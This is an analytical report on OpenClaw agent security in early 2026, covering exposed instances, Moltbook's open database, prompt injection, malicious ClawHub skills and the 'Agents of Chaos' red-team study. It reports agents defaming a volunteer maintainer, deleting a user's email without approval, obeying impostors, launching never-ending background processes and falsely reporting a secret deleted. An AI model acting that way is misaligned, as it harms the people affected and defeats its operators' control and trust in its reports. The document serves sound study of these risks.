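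Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports SecurityScorecard's first count of 40,214 exposed instances at 28,663 unique internet addresses. There are 11,551 (29 percent) fewer addresses than instances because one machine can run several copies or be reachable in several places.

Based on external scans, SecurityScorecard judged 12,812 instances to be exploitable, meaning an attacker could run commands on the machine. If each had its own address, counting only these instances removes another 15,851 addresses, or 55 percent of those remaining, and leaves a little under a third of the headline figure.

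That figure may also have been too low. SecurityScorecard saw an active control panel on 23,505 instances, and 18,328 of those panels still had "Clawdbot" or "Moltbot" in the title. The software was renamed OpenClaw on January 29, when the version that fixed CVE-2026-25253 came out, so a panel with an older title was almost certainly missing the fix. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found one of the older names in 91 percent of a sample of 17,470 titles. The paper mistook Clawdbot for a separate, well-maintained version of the software, when it was the oldest version.

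The data includes no confirmed takeovers of OpenClaw copies, including the 12,812 that were exploitable. SecurityScorecard linked 549 instances to "prior breach activity", and Infosecurity Magazine presented them as evidence that intrusions were already happening. But SecurityScorecard explains elsewhere in its report that such a link means the organization hosting the copy appears in records of earlier data breaches. A company could have lost customer passwords years before anyone there installed OpenClaw.

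A count of zero confirmed cases does not rule out attacks. *Intruder Research Warns of Widespread Data Exposure Risks in Moltbot*, a press release carried by 01net, states that the security company Intruder had observed real attacks, including theft of credentials. MITRE (2026), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, describes a security researcher who found hundreds of open control panels on January 25. The researcher read the keys to connected applications, gave the agent orders through its chat window, and gained full control of the container in which it ran. Takeover was therefore practical, but it is unknown how often criminals did it in those weeks.

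In the updated version of SecurityScorecard's report, the count of instances linked to earlier breaches rose from 549 to 53,300, almost a hundredfold, while the number of addresses rose only from 28,663 to 42,900. SecurityScorecard must have changed how it matched the records or what it counted, because a wave of break-ins could not have caused that increase, given what the link means.

SecurityScorecard reports that about 33.8 percent of the instances it had checked against its other data showed a link to a breach. If the 53,300 are that 33.8 percent, it had checked about 158,000 instances, or nearly four for every address. That would also explain the February headline in The Register, a technology news site, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. Headlines of 42,900 and 135,000 could both have been right if the first figure was for addresses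 and the second for instances. Penligent, a security vendor, traces a still higher claim of more than 220,000 to the same live dashboard.

CyberDesserts compared the 135,000 with its own count of 63,070 and concluded that warnings and better configuration had cut exposure by about 53 percent in six weeks. But its count came from Censys's search tool, which counts machines, so the closer comparison is SecurityScorecard's 42,900 addresses. By that comparison, exposure would have risen by 47 percent. Some operators surely closed their panels, but the two counts aren't enough to tell whether the total went up or down.

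The percentages have similar problems. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 63 percent of deployments were vulnerable, but 12,812 is 32 percent of the instances and 45 percent of the addresses. The updated report gives 35.4 percent, which matches its figures (15,200 out of 42,900). SecurityScorecard also reported that the total rose from 24,034 to 40,214 within a day, but the first number came from a search of page titles and the second from a search for icons, so an unknown part of the increase came from the change of method. Jeremy Turner, SecurityScorecard's head of threat research, said in its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* that the total kept growing after the first day. He usually sees the opposite once a flaw becomes public, and he attributed the growth to new users arriving faster than existing users secured their copies.

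### A hobby project on rented servers

When OX Security reported the unencrypted keys, Steinberger replied, according to ClawDocs: "This is a tech preview. A hobby. If you wanna help, send a PR." (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to the code.) The documentation similarly assumed one trusted operator on a private machine, and it advised using an encrypted tunnel for remote access instead of putting the gateway on the public internet. On this view, the software was for technical people who knew what they were doing, and copies were exposed because users had ignored the instructions.

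The maintainers had a point about the default settings. SecurityScorecard wrote that OpenClaw accepted connections from the whole internet by default. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* checked this against the code and found it true only of the container version. Censys also described local connections as the default. The gateway also would not start in the more open setting without a password or token, a rule the developers had tightened on January 26. Before SecurityScorecard's report came out, they had fixed every flaw it named.

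But containers are a common way to install software on rented servers, so many of the people who were not using a private machine got the riskier default. As with Langflow's fix, the tightened login rule protected only those who updated. Most of the panels SecurityScorecard could date from their titles were older than the repairs. An unpaid hobbyist could reasonably say that protecting these users was not his job.

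The exposed machines did not look much like private computers. About half of the 63,070 instances in the March count ran on cloud services from the Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. CyberDesserts found that roughly half of the machines also ran a web server, and thousands ran a database. It is unknown whether the databases held anything valuable. One copy in Malaysia was on a storage device that also offered remote desktop access.

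Scans find only exposed copies. They miss anyone who ran OpenClaw on a laptop as the documentation advised, and there may have been many such people. The scans show that tens of thousands of operators did not use the software as its makers intended, but not what share of all operators they were.

Token Security found unauthorized copies of OpenClaw at 22 percent of its business customers, and Noma Security reported that 53 percent of its own had given the software privileged access over a single weekend, according to ClawDocs. Both companies sell protection against this kind of risk, and their customers are not a random sample. The South Korean technology firms Naver, Kakao and Karrot were concerned enough to ban OpenClaw from their networks.

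In China, crowds attended public events outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have OpenClaw installed. These people were probably not the technical users that the maintainers had in mind. Local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi subsidized companies that built on OpenClaw, but on March 11 the national authorities restricted it in state enterprises and government agencies, and told bank employees to report any copies they had already installed.

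SecurityScorecard argued that the immediate danger was access and had little to do with autonomous AI. For early 2026 this seems right, since a takeover by an intruder is criminal misuse, not a loss of control. Turner expected someone to combine the exposed machines into a botnet, a large group of hijacked computers controlled by one person. He noted that they offered computing power and a permanent connection, and OpenClaw's own scheduled jobs would help an intruder keep access. An agent running without anyone's permission would need the same things.

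Model providers could do little about the exposed copies. An intruder who controls the gateway sends instructions through the operator's channel and uses the operator's paid API key, so the requests look to Anthropic or OpenAI like those of an ordinary customer. Training a model to ignore instructions hidden in emails does not help when the instructions appear to come from the operator. Cancelling the key would leave the control panel exposed and the software without the update, and the intruder could connect the agent to a different model.

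## The open database at Moltbook, January 2026

On January 28, 2026, Matt Schlicht, chief executive of the startup Octane AI, launched Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that looks much like Reddit. Agents post, comment, vote and form topic groups, and people are only supposed to watch. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Schlicht wrote on X that he "didn't write one line of code" for the site. An AI assistant had built it from his description.

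Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, and their operators connected them by installing a Moltbook skill. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) examines 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files. The skill included an instruction to add Moltbook to the agent's heartbeat, its recurring routine. On each visit, the agent downloaded a checklist from Moltbook's server and worked through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The visits were hours apart at first, then every thirty minutes from February 5.

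### The missing access rule

Moltbook stored its data in Supabase, a database service popular among people who build software with AI. Websites that use Supabase normally include a key that any visitor can see. This is safe as long as the database has rules about which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the public key gave every visitor an administrator's access. The cloud security company Wiz helped repair the fault. Its report, *Hacking Moltbook*, says Wiz researchers found the key within minutes of browsing the site like ordinary users.

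The database held about 4.75 million records, including about 1.5 million tokens, one for each registered agent. Anyone with a token could post and send messages as that agent. The tokens worked only on Moltbook, so they did not give access to anyone's email or computer. The database also exposed about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations contained unencrypted keys to other services, including keys belonging to customers of OpenAI, which had no part in the mistake.

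Wiz reported the fault to Schlicht at 22:06 UTC on January 31. By 23:29 Moltbook had closed off the records of agents and their owners, and by 00:13 the private messages. At 00:31 Wiz discovered that it could still change posts, and demonstrated this by turning one into a test notice. Moltbook blocked changes at 00:44 and closed the last exposed records at 01:00 on February 1. The repair took several rounds of fixes over nearly three hours, although Wiz traced the problem to a single setting.

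Jameson O'Reilly, a security researcher, had found the same fault independently. He demonstrated it to 404 Media, which published *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* on January 31. O'Reilly had also warned Schlicht, who replied that he would have AI try to fix the fault, according to Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*. O'Reilly doubted that Moltbook would replace the leaked tokens, because that would lock out every agent and the site might have no other way to reach their owners.

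Moltbook did replace them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the site went offline for about 44 hours, and that operators had to reconnect their agents by hand when it returned on February 3. Li gives both January 31 and February 1 as the start of the shutdown. Only February 1 fits a 44-hour shutdown, and Wiz was still editing a live post in the first hour of that day.

### One feed with many readers

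The ability to change posts was more dangerous than the leak because AI agents were reading the posts. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that many of the agents could also use their owners' files, passwords and online services. An instruction hidden in a post could reach all of these agents.

An intruder has to find and take over each exposed copy of OpenClaw separately. On Moltbook, a single altered post could in principle have reached every agent that opened it, even those on private laptops, because of a database setting their owners did not control. O'Reilly also worried that agents would trust their own past posts, which an attacker could have altered across hundreds of thousands of accounts. According to Fortune (2026), Simon Willison saw Moltbook as the likeliest candidate at the time for a "Challenger disaster". The space shuttle Challenger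 broke apart in 1986 after managers ignored safety warnings.

An attacker who can reach an agent may still fail to hijack it, and Tran (2026) points out in *Lessons from Moltbook* that the damage also depends on the agent's permissions. The best evidence that agents acted on what they read comes from Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, which reports that posts in a harmless test led more than 1,000 agents to visit a web page within a week. Zenity counted internet addresses, so the number of agents is approximate. Many agents that would open a link might also refuse to do something riskier, such as sending money or handing over a password.

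Nobody is known to have used the database fault to hijack agents. The only reported change is Wiz's own test notice. But the database may have been open for more than three days, and tampering could have gone unnoticed. Wiz warned that this cast doubt on all the posts, votes and scores from that time.

People also tried to hijack agents through ordinary posts, which required no access to the database. The *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), from the Norwegian research institute Simula, counted 506 prompt injections among 22,614 posts and comments from the first 72 hours, or about 2 percent. According to Tran, a single actor was behind most of them. It is unknown how many of these attempts succeeded.

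*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports a much higher figure, finding language that could prompt other agents to act in 18.4 percent of 39,026 posts. This figure calls for more caution because the study searched for commands and imperative wording, which can appear in friendly advice on organizing a calendar as well as in an attack.

The checklist on Moltbook's server was another point of failure shared by every connected agent. Whoever controlled that file could give all of them new instructions without breaking into anything. Nobody has reported that the database fault extended to it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that changes to the instruction files were often followed by changes across the whole site. After Moltbook capped what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell from about 33 to 4. The drop doesn't prove that the agents followed the instructions,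 since a server can enforce a cap whether or not agents have read about it.

The checklist is better evidence. Agents mostly ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until Moltbook made it an explicit step. When Moltbook redesigned the checklist around March 1, posts per day fell by 48 percent. Some of that fall may have had other causes, because activity on the site was erratic and had more than doubled the week before.

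One advantage of depending on a single site was that when Moltbook went offline in February, every agent lost access to the feed at once. Without that shared site, no one could have cut off tens of thousands of separate copies of OpenClaw at the same time. The shutdown could not remove anything an agent had already copied into its own memory files.

### How many agents, and who directed them

Within days of its launch, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents. Agents on the site debated whether they were conscious, founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and proposed a language that people could not read. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy was nearly as enthusiastic at first, but soon described the site as "a dumpster fire" and advised people not to run such agents on their own computers.

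Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the database for the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, or one for every 88 agents. Moltbook didn't limit how fast anyone could register accounts. NDTV reported that Gal Nagli of Wiz said his own agent had registered 500,000, a third of the claimed total. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* gives about 124,000 posts for the 1.5 million agents, so more than nine in ten accounts had never posted.

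The average of 88 agents per owner could therefore have come from a few people registering accounts in bulk, and does not mean that a typical owner ran 88. Zerhoudi and colleagues later looked at 106,916 owners' accounts on X and found that all but eight were linked to exactly one agent. They concluded that there were no bot farms, but this evidence does not rule them out. Owners verified an agent by posting about it on X, so anyone who wanted many verified agents had a reason to open many X accounts. About 71 percent of the owners' accounts had neither a picture nor a description, and the median account had no followers.

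Moltbook also had no way to check that a poster was an AI. A person could post directly through the same interface the agents used, or tell an agent what to write. Li tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones. A heartbeat should space an agent's posts fairly evenly, while a person who steps in makes the spacing irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap, and classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

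Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent looked autonomous and 54.8 percent human-influenced. The rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral themes, including machine consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from the suggested topics in Moltbook's skill file. Manifestos against humanity made up 0.43 percent of posts before the shutdown and 0.06 percent afterward.

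These percentages are rough. Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-directed to test the method on, and 82 percent of accounts had posted too little to classify. Uneven timing can also come from software. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 most active accounts still running in March, whose typical gap between actions was under four minutes, far too fast for a person typing. Li mainly checked the method against the shutdown, but says in one place that human-directed accounts came back first and in another that the automatic ones did.

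The sceptics also have evidence that does not depend on timing. Some of the worst accounts had names such as "AdolfHitler". Michael Riegler, one of the Simula researchers, says in *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that people had instructed these accounts to behave as they did. Platformer reported that many of the most popular posts on X about Moltbook were fake.

The agents also did not interact much. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied 1.3 million posts up to March 9 and found that 91 percent of authors whose posts drew comments never joined the discussion. In 86 percent of discussions, no comment received a reply. Posts in the chess group were about other topics.

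The main evidence on the other side comes from De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026). In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, they analyzed over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents and found several of the statistical patterns of human communities. For example, a small share of posts attracted most of the attention, and interest in a post faded over time much as it does among humans. But a site that shows popular posts to more readers can produce such patterns even if the readers never cooperate.

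Claims that the agents were organizing themselves therefore have little support. Some surely posted without being prompted, but the most alarming material mostly seems to have come from people, and there is almost no sign of agents pursuing a shared plan. Agents that readily follow text from a website are unlikely to revolt, but a stranger can direct them. Operators could prevent this by removing the skill or stopping their agents.

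### The sale to Meta

Meta announced on March 10 that it had bought Moltbook, according to Republic World's *Meta Acquires AI Agent Social Network Moltbook* (2026). The price is not public. Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI research division. In The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, a Meta spokesperson praised the founders' idea of connecting agents through "an always-on directory" and promised "secure" products for everyone. Meta could protect the database and the checklist far better than a startup, but it had no control over what the agents' operators allowed them to do. In June the site listed about 2.9 million registered agents, of which about 207,000 had a verified human owner.

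## Agents that acted without supervision, February 2026

In three of the best-documented agent failures of February 2026, OpenClaw agents did damage with access that their operators had deliberately given them. None of the three involved a stolen key or a break-in. One agent publicly attacked a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Another deleted a safety researcher's email while she tried to stop it. Six other agents took part in an experiment in which twenty researchers tried to talk them into misbehaving.

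### The article about Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free tool for drawing charts in the Python programming language. People download it about 130 million times a month. The volunteers who review proposed changes were receiving so much poor AI-written code that they had begun to require a person who understood the code to take responsibility for each proposal.

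On Tuesday, February 10, an agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make matplotlib faster, by roughly 36 percent according to NDTV. Willison (2026) thought the account probably ran on OpenClaw, partly because its profile had crab, shrimp and lobster emoji. Shambaugh closed the proposal under the rule about human contributors. He had also written up the task as an exercise for beginners, which took him longer than making the change himself would have.

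The agent replied with a link to an article on its own blog. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes how the agent searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him elsewhere on the web, and presented invented details as fact. In about 1,100 words, the agent accused him of prejudice and blamed his decision on insecurity. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable".

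Shambaugh later reconstructed the timing from the agent's public activity on GitHub. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and Shambaugh estimates that it published the article about eight hours in. On Wednesday the agent posted an apology for breaking the project's code of conduct, according to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026). It then kept proposing changes to other projects.

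The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the article appeared and said they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on a virtual machine isolated from the operator's own computer and had its own accounts. The operator had told it to schedule almost all of its own work, including finding projects, proposing changes and answering comments. It kept a blog so that the operator could read about its work without getting messages. When it did report a comment, the operator usually told it to respond instead of asking.

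The isolated machine protected the operator's personal data from the agent, a precaution many OpenClaw users had not managed to take, but it did not protect the people the agent dealt with.

The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent did. It is unclear whether the operator intended this. A provider that noticed a problem could have cancelled only its own key, and the operator could have continued with another company's model. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026), the model behind the agent remains unidentified, so outsiders cannot tell which company's safety training failed to prevent the article.

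The operator said their only correction after the agent reported the angry reaction was "you should act more professional". They did not explain why they left it running for six more days. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and the GitHub account then became inactive.

### The personality file and the question of who gave the order

The operator published the agent's personality file, `SOUL.md`. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and encouraged it to have strong opinions, push back against bullying and champion free speech. It also instructed the agent not to leak private information or be an "asshole". The file did not mention retaliation or contain any of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's refusals. Shambaugh found it most remarkable that the file was so ordinary.

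The operator may not have written some of the lines. An OpenClaw agent can edit its own personality file, and the operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. The agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, where it could have picked up new material. But several lines contain spelling mistakes that look like a person's.

Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the article without direction, a 20 percent chance that its operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI.

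The activity record makes it very unlikely that a person wrote the posts. The activity continued at regular intervals for 59 hours, which a person would not do, and the two long posts came too close together for a person to have researched and written them. But the record does not show whether the operator gave the order. One message to the agent at the eighth hour would have left no trace on GitHub, and there is no public log of the operator's messages.

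The agent's later behavior somewhat supports the operator's account. It apologized within about a day and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to cause trouble. Shambaugh also noticed that the operator's statement differed in style from the agent's posts, including in the shape of the apostrophes. This suggests that the agent wrote its own posts, but it does not show who chose their subject.

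Shambaugh also saw the article staying up after the apology as evidence that the operator was absent. This evidence is weak because The Register found that the article was gone from the blog and could not determine who had removed it.

The main reason for doubt is that the operator is anonymous and had an obvious interest in playing down their own part. Their statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", though a "not" is presumably missing. Somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading on the programmers' forum Hacker News. That could have been a motive for staging the affair, but Shambaugh thought the cryptocurrency's creators were more likely to be unconnected opportunists.

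In a March interview with Weiss (2026, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*), Shambaugh still considered the hands-off account "more probable than not." That judgment seems fair, although it relies on the word of someone nobody can identify. Even the operator's version describes serious negligence. The operator gave a combative agent a public blog, told it to answer critics without asking first, and did not read what it published.

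Shambaugh argues that whether someone ordered the attack makes little difference to the people such agents target, since easy, untraceable harassment is now possible either way. It matters more for the risk of losing control. An agent that attacks someone on orders is being misused, but if this agent acted without orders, its harmful behavior came from an unremarkable description of a character, and nobody had to intend it.

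About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its blog rather than his account. The news site Ars Technica then published a story about the dispute containing quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and later retracted it.

Shambaugh called the agent's article defamatory in February, but by March he no longer thought it was libelous. He told Weiss that anyone wanting to take legal action would first have to subpoena GitHub and Google to trace the operator. GitHub allows automated accounts if the holder gives a valid email address and accepts responsibility for what the account does, but these conditions don't reveal the holder's identity to the victim.

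### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, works on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. On February 23 she wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had raced through her inbox deleting email. Fortune reported in early March that the post had nearly 10 million views.

Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a small practice inbox, where it worked well. She then gave it access to her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of messages. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it to end its processes.

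Yue blamed compaction. When a session outgrows the model's context window, the platform compresses the earlier part to make room. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the compression lost her instruction to wait for approval. The practice inbox had been too small to trigger it, so weeks of successful testing could not have revealed the problem.

Yue's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Losing the order to wait would explain why the agent did not ask for approval, but not why it acted when she had only requested suggestions. Another user wondered whether the agent had standing instructions to be proactive. Yue said she had removed all the ones she could find and had not yet figured out this part.

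It is also unclear how much email she permanently lost. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails despite repeated commands to stop. Many mail services keep deleted messages for a few weeks, so she may have recovered most of them.

The agent apologized and wrote a rule into its memory that it must show its plan and get approval before acting. A rule saved there is more durable than one typed into a chat, because OpenClaw gives the model its main instruction files again on every turn. But the model can still fail to follow it, as the Replit agent failed to follow Jason Lemkin's order. A key that let the agent read mail but not delete it would have protected the inbox whatever the model did.

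Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said success with the practice inbox had made her overconfident. Most hobbyists know less than she does about how AI systems go wrong, so they are unlikely to be more careful.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced failures of this sort. They ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock on separate rented virtual machines. Four (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an operator, whom the study calls its owner. The team connected the agents to email and the chat service Discord, and the agents could run any command and rewrite their own instructions.

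For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. Most of the researchers had no authority over the agents they approached. The agents answered strangers on Discord and by email, so the researchers did not need to break into anything.

Not all of the paper's eleven case studies describe failures by an agent. In one, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and the two worked out why the method failed on Mira's machine. In another, Moonshot's service cut off Quinn's answers about Chinese political topics, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. A provider can therefore interrupt a self-hosted agent mid-task, though this task was harmless.

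Most of the other cases were less benign. Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Jarvis refused to give a researcher a Social Security number from an email, but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email. The following four failures matter most to whether people can keep control of an agent.

In the first case, a researcher who was not Ash's owner told Ash a made-up password, asked it to keep the password secret, and then asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message. It eventually proposed resetting its whole email setup, and asked the researcher, not its owner, to confirm. After the reset, Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message on the mail company's website. He had to reinstall Ash's mail program by hand.

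Ash also did not reliably recognize its owner. When a researcher switched to the owner's display name in an existing conversation, Ash checked the account's permanent ID and refused to cooperate, but in a new private conversation it accepted the name as proof of identity. The impostor could then have it delete its memory and personality files and give someone else administrative access. Writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions would partly fix this on Discord, but many other services have no equally reliable identifier.

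Another researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a shared "constitution" for the Discord server and keep a link to it in its memory. The document was on a web page that the researcher could still edit, a weakness it shared with Moltbook's checklist. Rules that the researcher added later led Ash to remove people from the server and to try to talk other agents into shutting down. Ash also passed the link to Jarvis without being asked.

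In the last of the four cases, two agents seemed to be stuck answering each other. Their owner panicked and took Flux down, then learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to create a real loop. They first asked Ash to keep checking its files for changes, but it stopped after a few minutes. On the second attempt, it started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. Later, a researcher told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages, and they kept going for at least nine days.

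That exchange used about 60,000 tokens, which would have cost only $3.60 even at GPT-4's 2023 price for output. The background programs are more worrying because they did not need a model and would have kept running even if the provider had cancelled the agent's key.

The agents also resisted some attacks. One researcher tried to get an agent to post a fake system announcement on Moltbook, with hidden instructions for other agents to send out their identifiers and spread a false alarm. The agent decoded the hidden text and refused. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image or claimed to have switched off its safety settings.

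In the other attempt, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claimed to be their owner, and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Neither agent believed the email. They asked for confirmation through the owner's Discord account and received it, but a thief in control of that account would have given the same answer. They rejected every other kind of proof the researcher offered. An owner who really had lost the account would have struggled to convince them and would have had to stop them through the hosting service.

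Most failed attempts looked like attacks, while successful ones tended to look like ordinary requests. The agents were fairly good at spotting suspicious wording but much worse at working out who had the right to ask for something.

### How little the agents did on their own

Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how rarely the agents acted on their own, since people initiated most of what the agents did. Heartbeats and scheduled tasks would have let an agent work toward a goal for days, but the agents hardly ever used them this way. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, and Ash did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously.

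Part of the reason may have been technical, since scheduled tasks often failed to run until the team installed a newer version of OpenClaw on February 10. Even after the update, the researchers did not see agents organize long projects for themselves unless an owner had explicitly told them how.

The agent MJ Rathbun ran for 59 hours because its operator, by their own account, had told it to set up scheduled tasks for almost everything and manage them itself. In February 2026, long unsupervised runs seem to have depended more on how operators configured their agents than on any tendency of the models to keep going. This is only partly reassuring, because anyone can give such an instruction in a sentence or two.

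The study rated the agents at level 2 on a 0-to-5 autonomy scale. At that level, an agent can do well-defined parts of a task, but it cannot reliably recognize when a situation is beyond it and hand over to a person. But the agents' permissions let them take actions suited to level 4, such as installing software and changing their own configuration. Shapira and colleagues warn that making agents more capable without fixing this mismatch could make it worse.

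The study does not show how often these failures happen. The researchers wanted to establish that the failures were possible, which takes only one example, and they did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several people had tried to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded. An agent that talks only to its operator would also face far fewer of these situations.

The study also does not fairly compare Kimi and Claude. Ash, which ran on Kimi, was involved in many of the worst cases, but the researchers did not give every agent the same requests the same number of times. The Claude agents obeyed strangers too. Mira, for example, moved files for a researcher who had no authority over it, and became more cautious only after Doug, which had refused the same request, warned it.

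### Who could have stopped the agents, and when

In all three cases someone had a working off switch, so none was a loss of control. The cases differed in how long that person took to use it.

| Case | Who could stop the agent | How long it took | What may have been permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | The operator; GitHub could have closed its account | About six days after the article | Copies of the article and the opinions it left behind |
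| Summer Yue's inbox | Yue, at the computer but not from her phone | As long as it took her to reach the machine | Any deleted email she could not restore |
| Ash's email reset | Its owner, who did not know about the request | Nobody stopped it in time | Little, since the owner reinstalled the program |
| Ash and Flux's exchange | Their owner | More than a week | The computing time |

Yue reacted fastest because she was watching and the damage was to her own email. MJ Rathbun's operator knew about the reaction to the article and could have ended the experiment, but the harm fell on someone else. Shambaugh had the strongest reason to stop the agent, but he could only ask.

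The cases also show that stopping an agent through chat is unreliable. Yue's commands from her phone did not work. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding to a researcher who was pressing it to make amends, but it had no way to block incoming messages and answered whenever someone new addressed it. Ending the process on the host machine is more dependable, but it may leave background programs running, like the two Ash started, so an operator has to look for those separately.

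Requiring a person's confirmation is a good safeguard only if the platform enforces it. Yue's agent lost the instruction to ask for confirmation, and Ash asked the wrong person. If OpenClaw had blocked each deletion until the operator approved it, neither mistake would have mattered. MJ Rathbun's operator would probably have turned off such a check, because the experiment was meant to run without one.

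If that operator had lost interest, the agent could have kept publishing until the money for its models ran out or somebody closed its accounts. GitHub could have suspended the agent's account at any time, which would have ended its work there, but the virtual machine would have kept running, and Shambaugh had no way to find out where it was.

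## Malicious add-ons and hijacked agents, spring 2026

By the time MJ Rathbun published its article about Scott Shambaugh, criminals were already uploading password stealers to ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. They could wait for someone to install one of these add-ons instead of finding an exposed copy of OpenClaw or stealing a login.

### Why a skill is riskier than an ordinary app

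Anthropic introduced skills for its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard. OpenAI's and Google's coding agents support it, and so does OpenClaw.

A skill's programs normally have the agent's full rights. Phone apps, by contrast, have to declare which permissions they want, and the operating system enforces the user's answer, while browser extensions run in a sandbox. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "consent gap" between what users approve and what a skill does. Once the user has approved a skill, it can read files, download code and open network connections without asking again.

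Skills, like many ordinary software packages, get full rights and little vetting. But a skill also adds written instructions that the model tends to follow, so part of an attack can be in plain prose. *MalSkills* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a skill that looks like a tool for diagnosing server problems. Its instructions, settings and program each seem harmless, but together they send the user's cloud keys to a stranger. A scanner that checks one file at a time would probably miss this.

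Anyone could publish a skill, and agents could install skills for themselves. Pirch and colleagues consider this ability to extend themselves the main difference between OpenClaw-style agents and earlier ones. The security company Koi wrote its report on ClawHub, the skill marketplace, in the voice of an OpenClaw agent called Alex, which had regularly installed skills from it before anyone checked them. ClawHub had 2,857 skills when Koi first audited it in early February, and more than 30,000 by March.

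### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

The most quoted figure about skills, that 26 percent of them contain a vulnerability, comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild*. The study examined 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, and did not sample ClawHub. Chang, Narajala and Habler of Cisco cited the figure when they announced a free scanner for skills, attributing it to "recent research". Others have since credited it to Cisco, including the survey *Security of OpenClaw Agents* by Wang and colleagues.

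Liu and colleagues counted code written to steal, careless code, and patterns that could enable harm even if nobody intended it as vulnerabilities. A skill could count as vulnerable because it asked for more permissions than it needed. Among skills for security testing, 67 percent counted as vulnerable, partly because their normal functions include actions that would be alarming in other tools. About 5.2 percent of all skills had a high-severity pattern, which the researchers thought strongly suggested malicious intent.

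When the researchers tested their detector on skills they had checked by hand, 86.7 percent of the skills it flagged were vulnerable, and it found 82.5 percent of the vulnerable ones. If those rates held for the whole collection, the false alarms and misses would nearly cancel out, and the true share would be about 27 percent. The 26 percent is therefore a reasonable measure of how much risky code was in circulation, but not of how many authors were trying to rob their users.

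In February, Yi Liu and a partly different team took up that question in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces and flagged 4,287 as suspicious. They then ran each flagged skill in an isolated container with fake keys and watched what it did. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously, and after reviewing those by hand, they confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630 of all the skills collected. A single actor had published more than half of the malicious skills.

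The true number is probably higher, because each test run lasted at most a minute and some skills may have been built to wait longer before acting. But 157 is only 0.16 percent of the collection, far below 5.2 percent, so most of the patterns that had looked malicious apparently were not.

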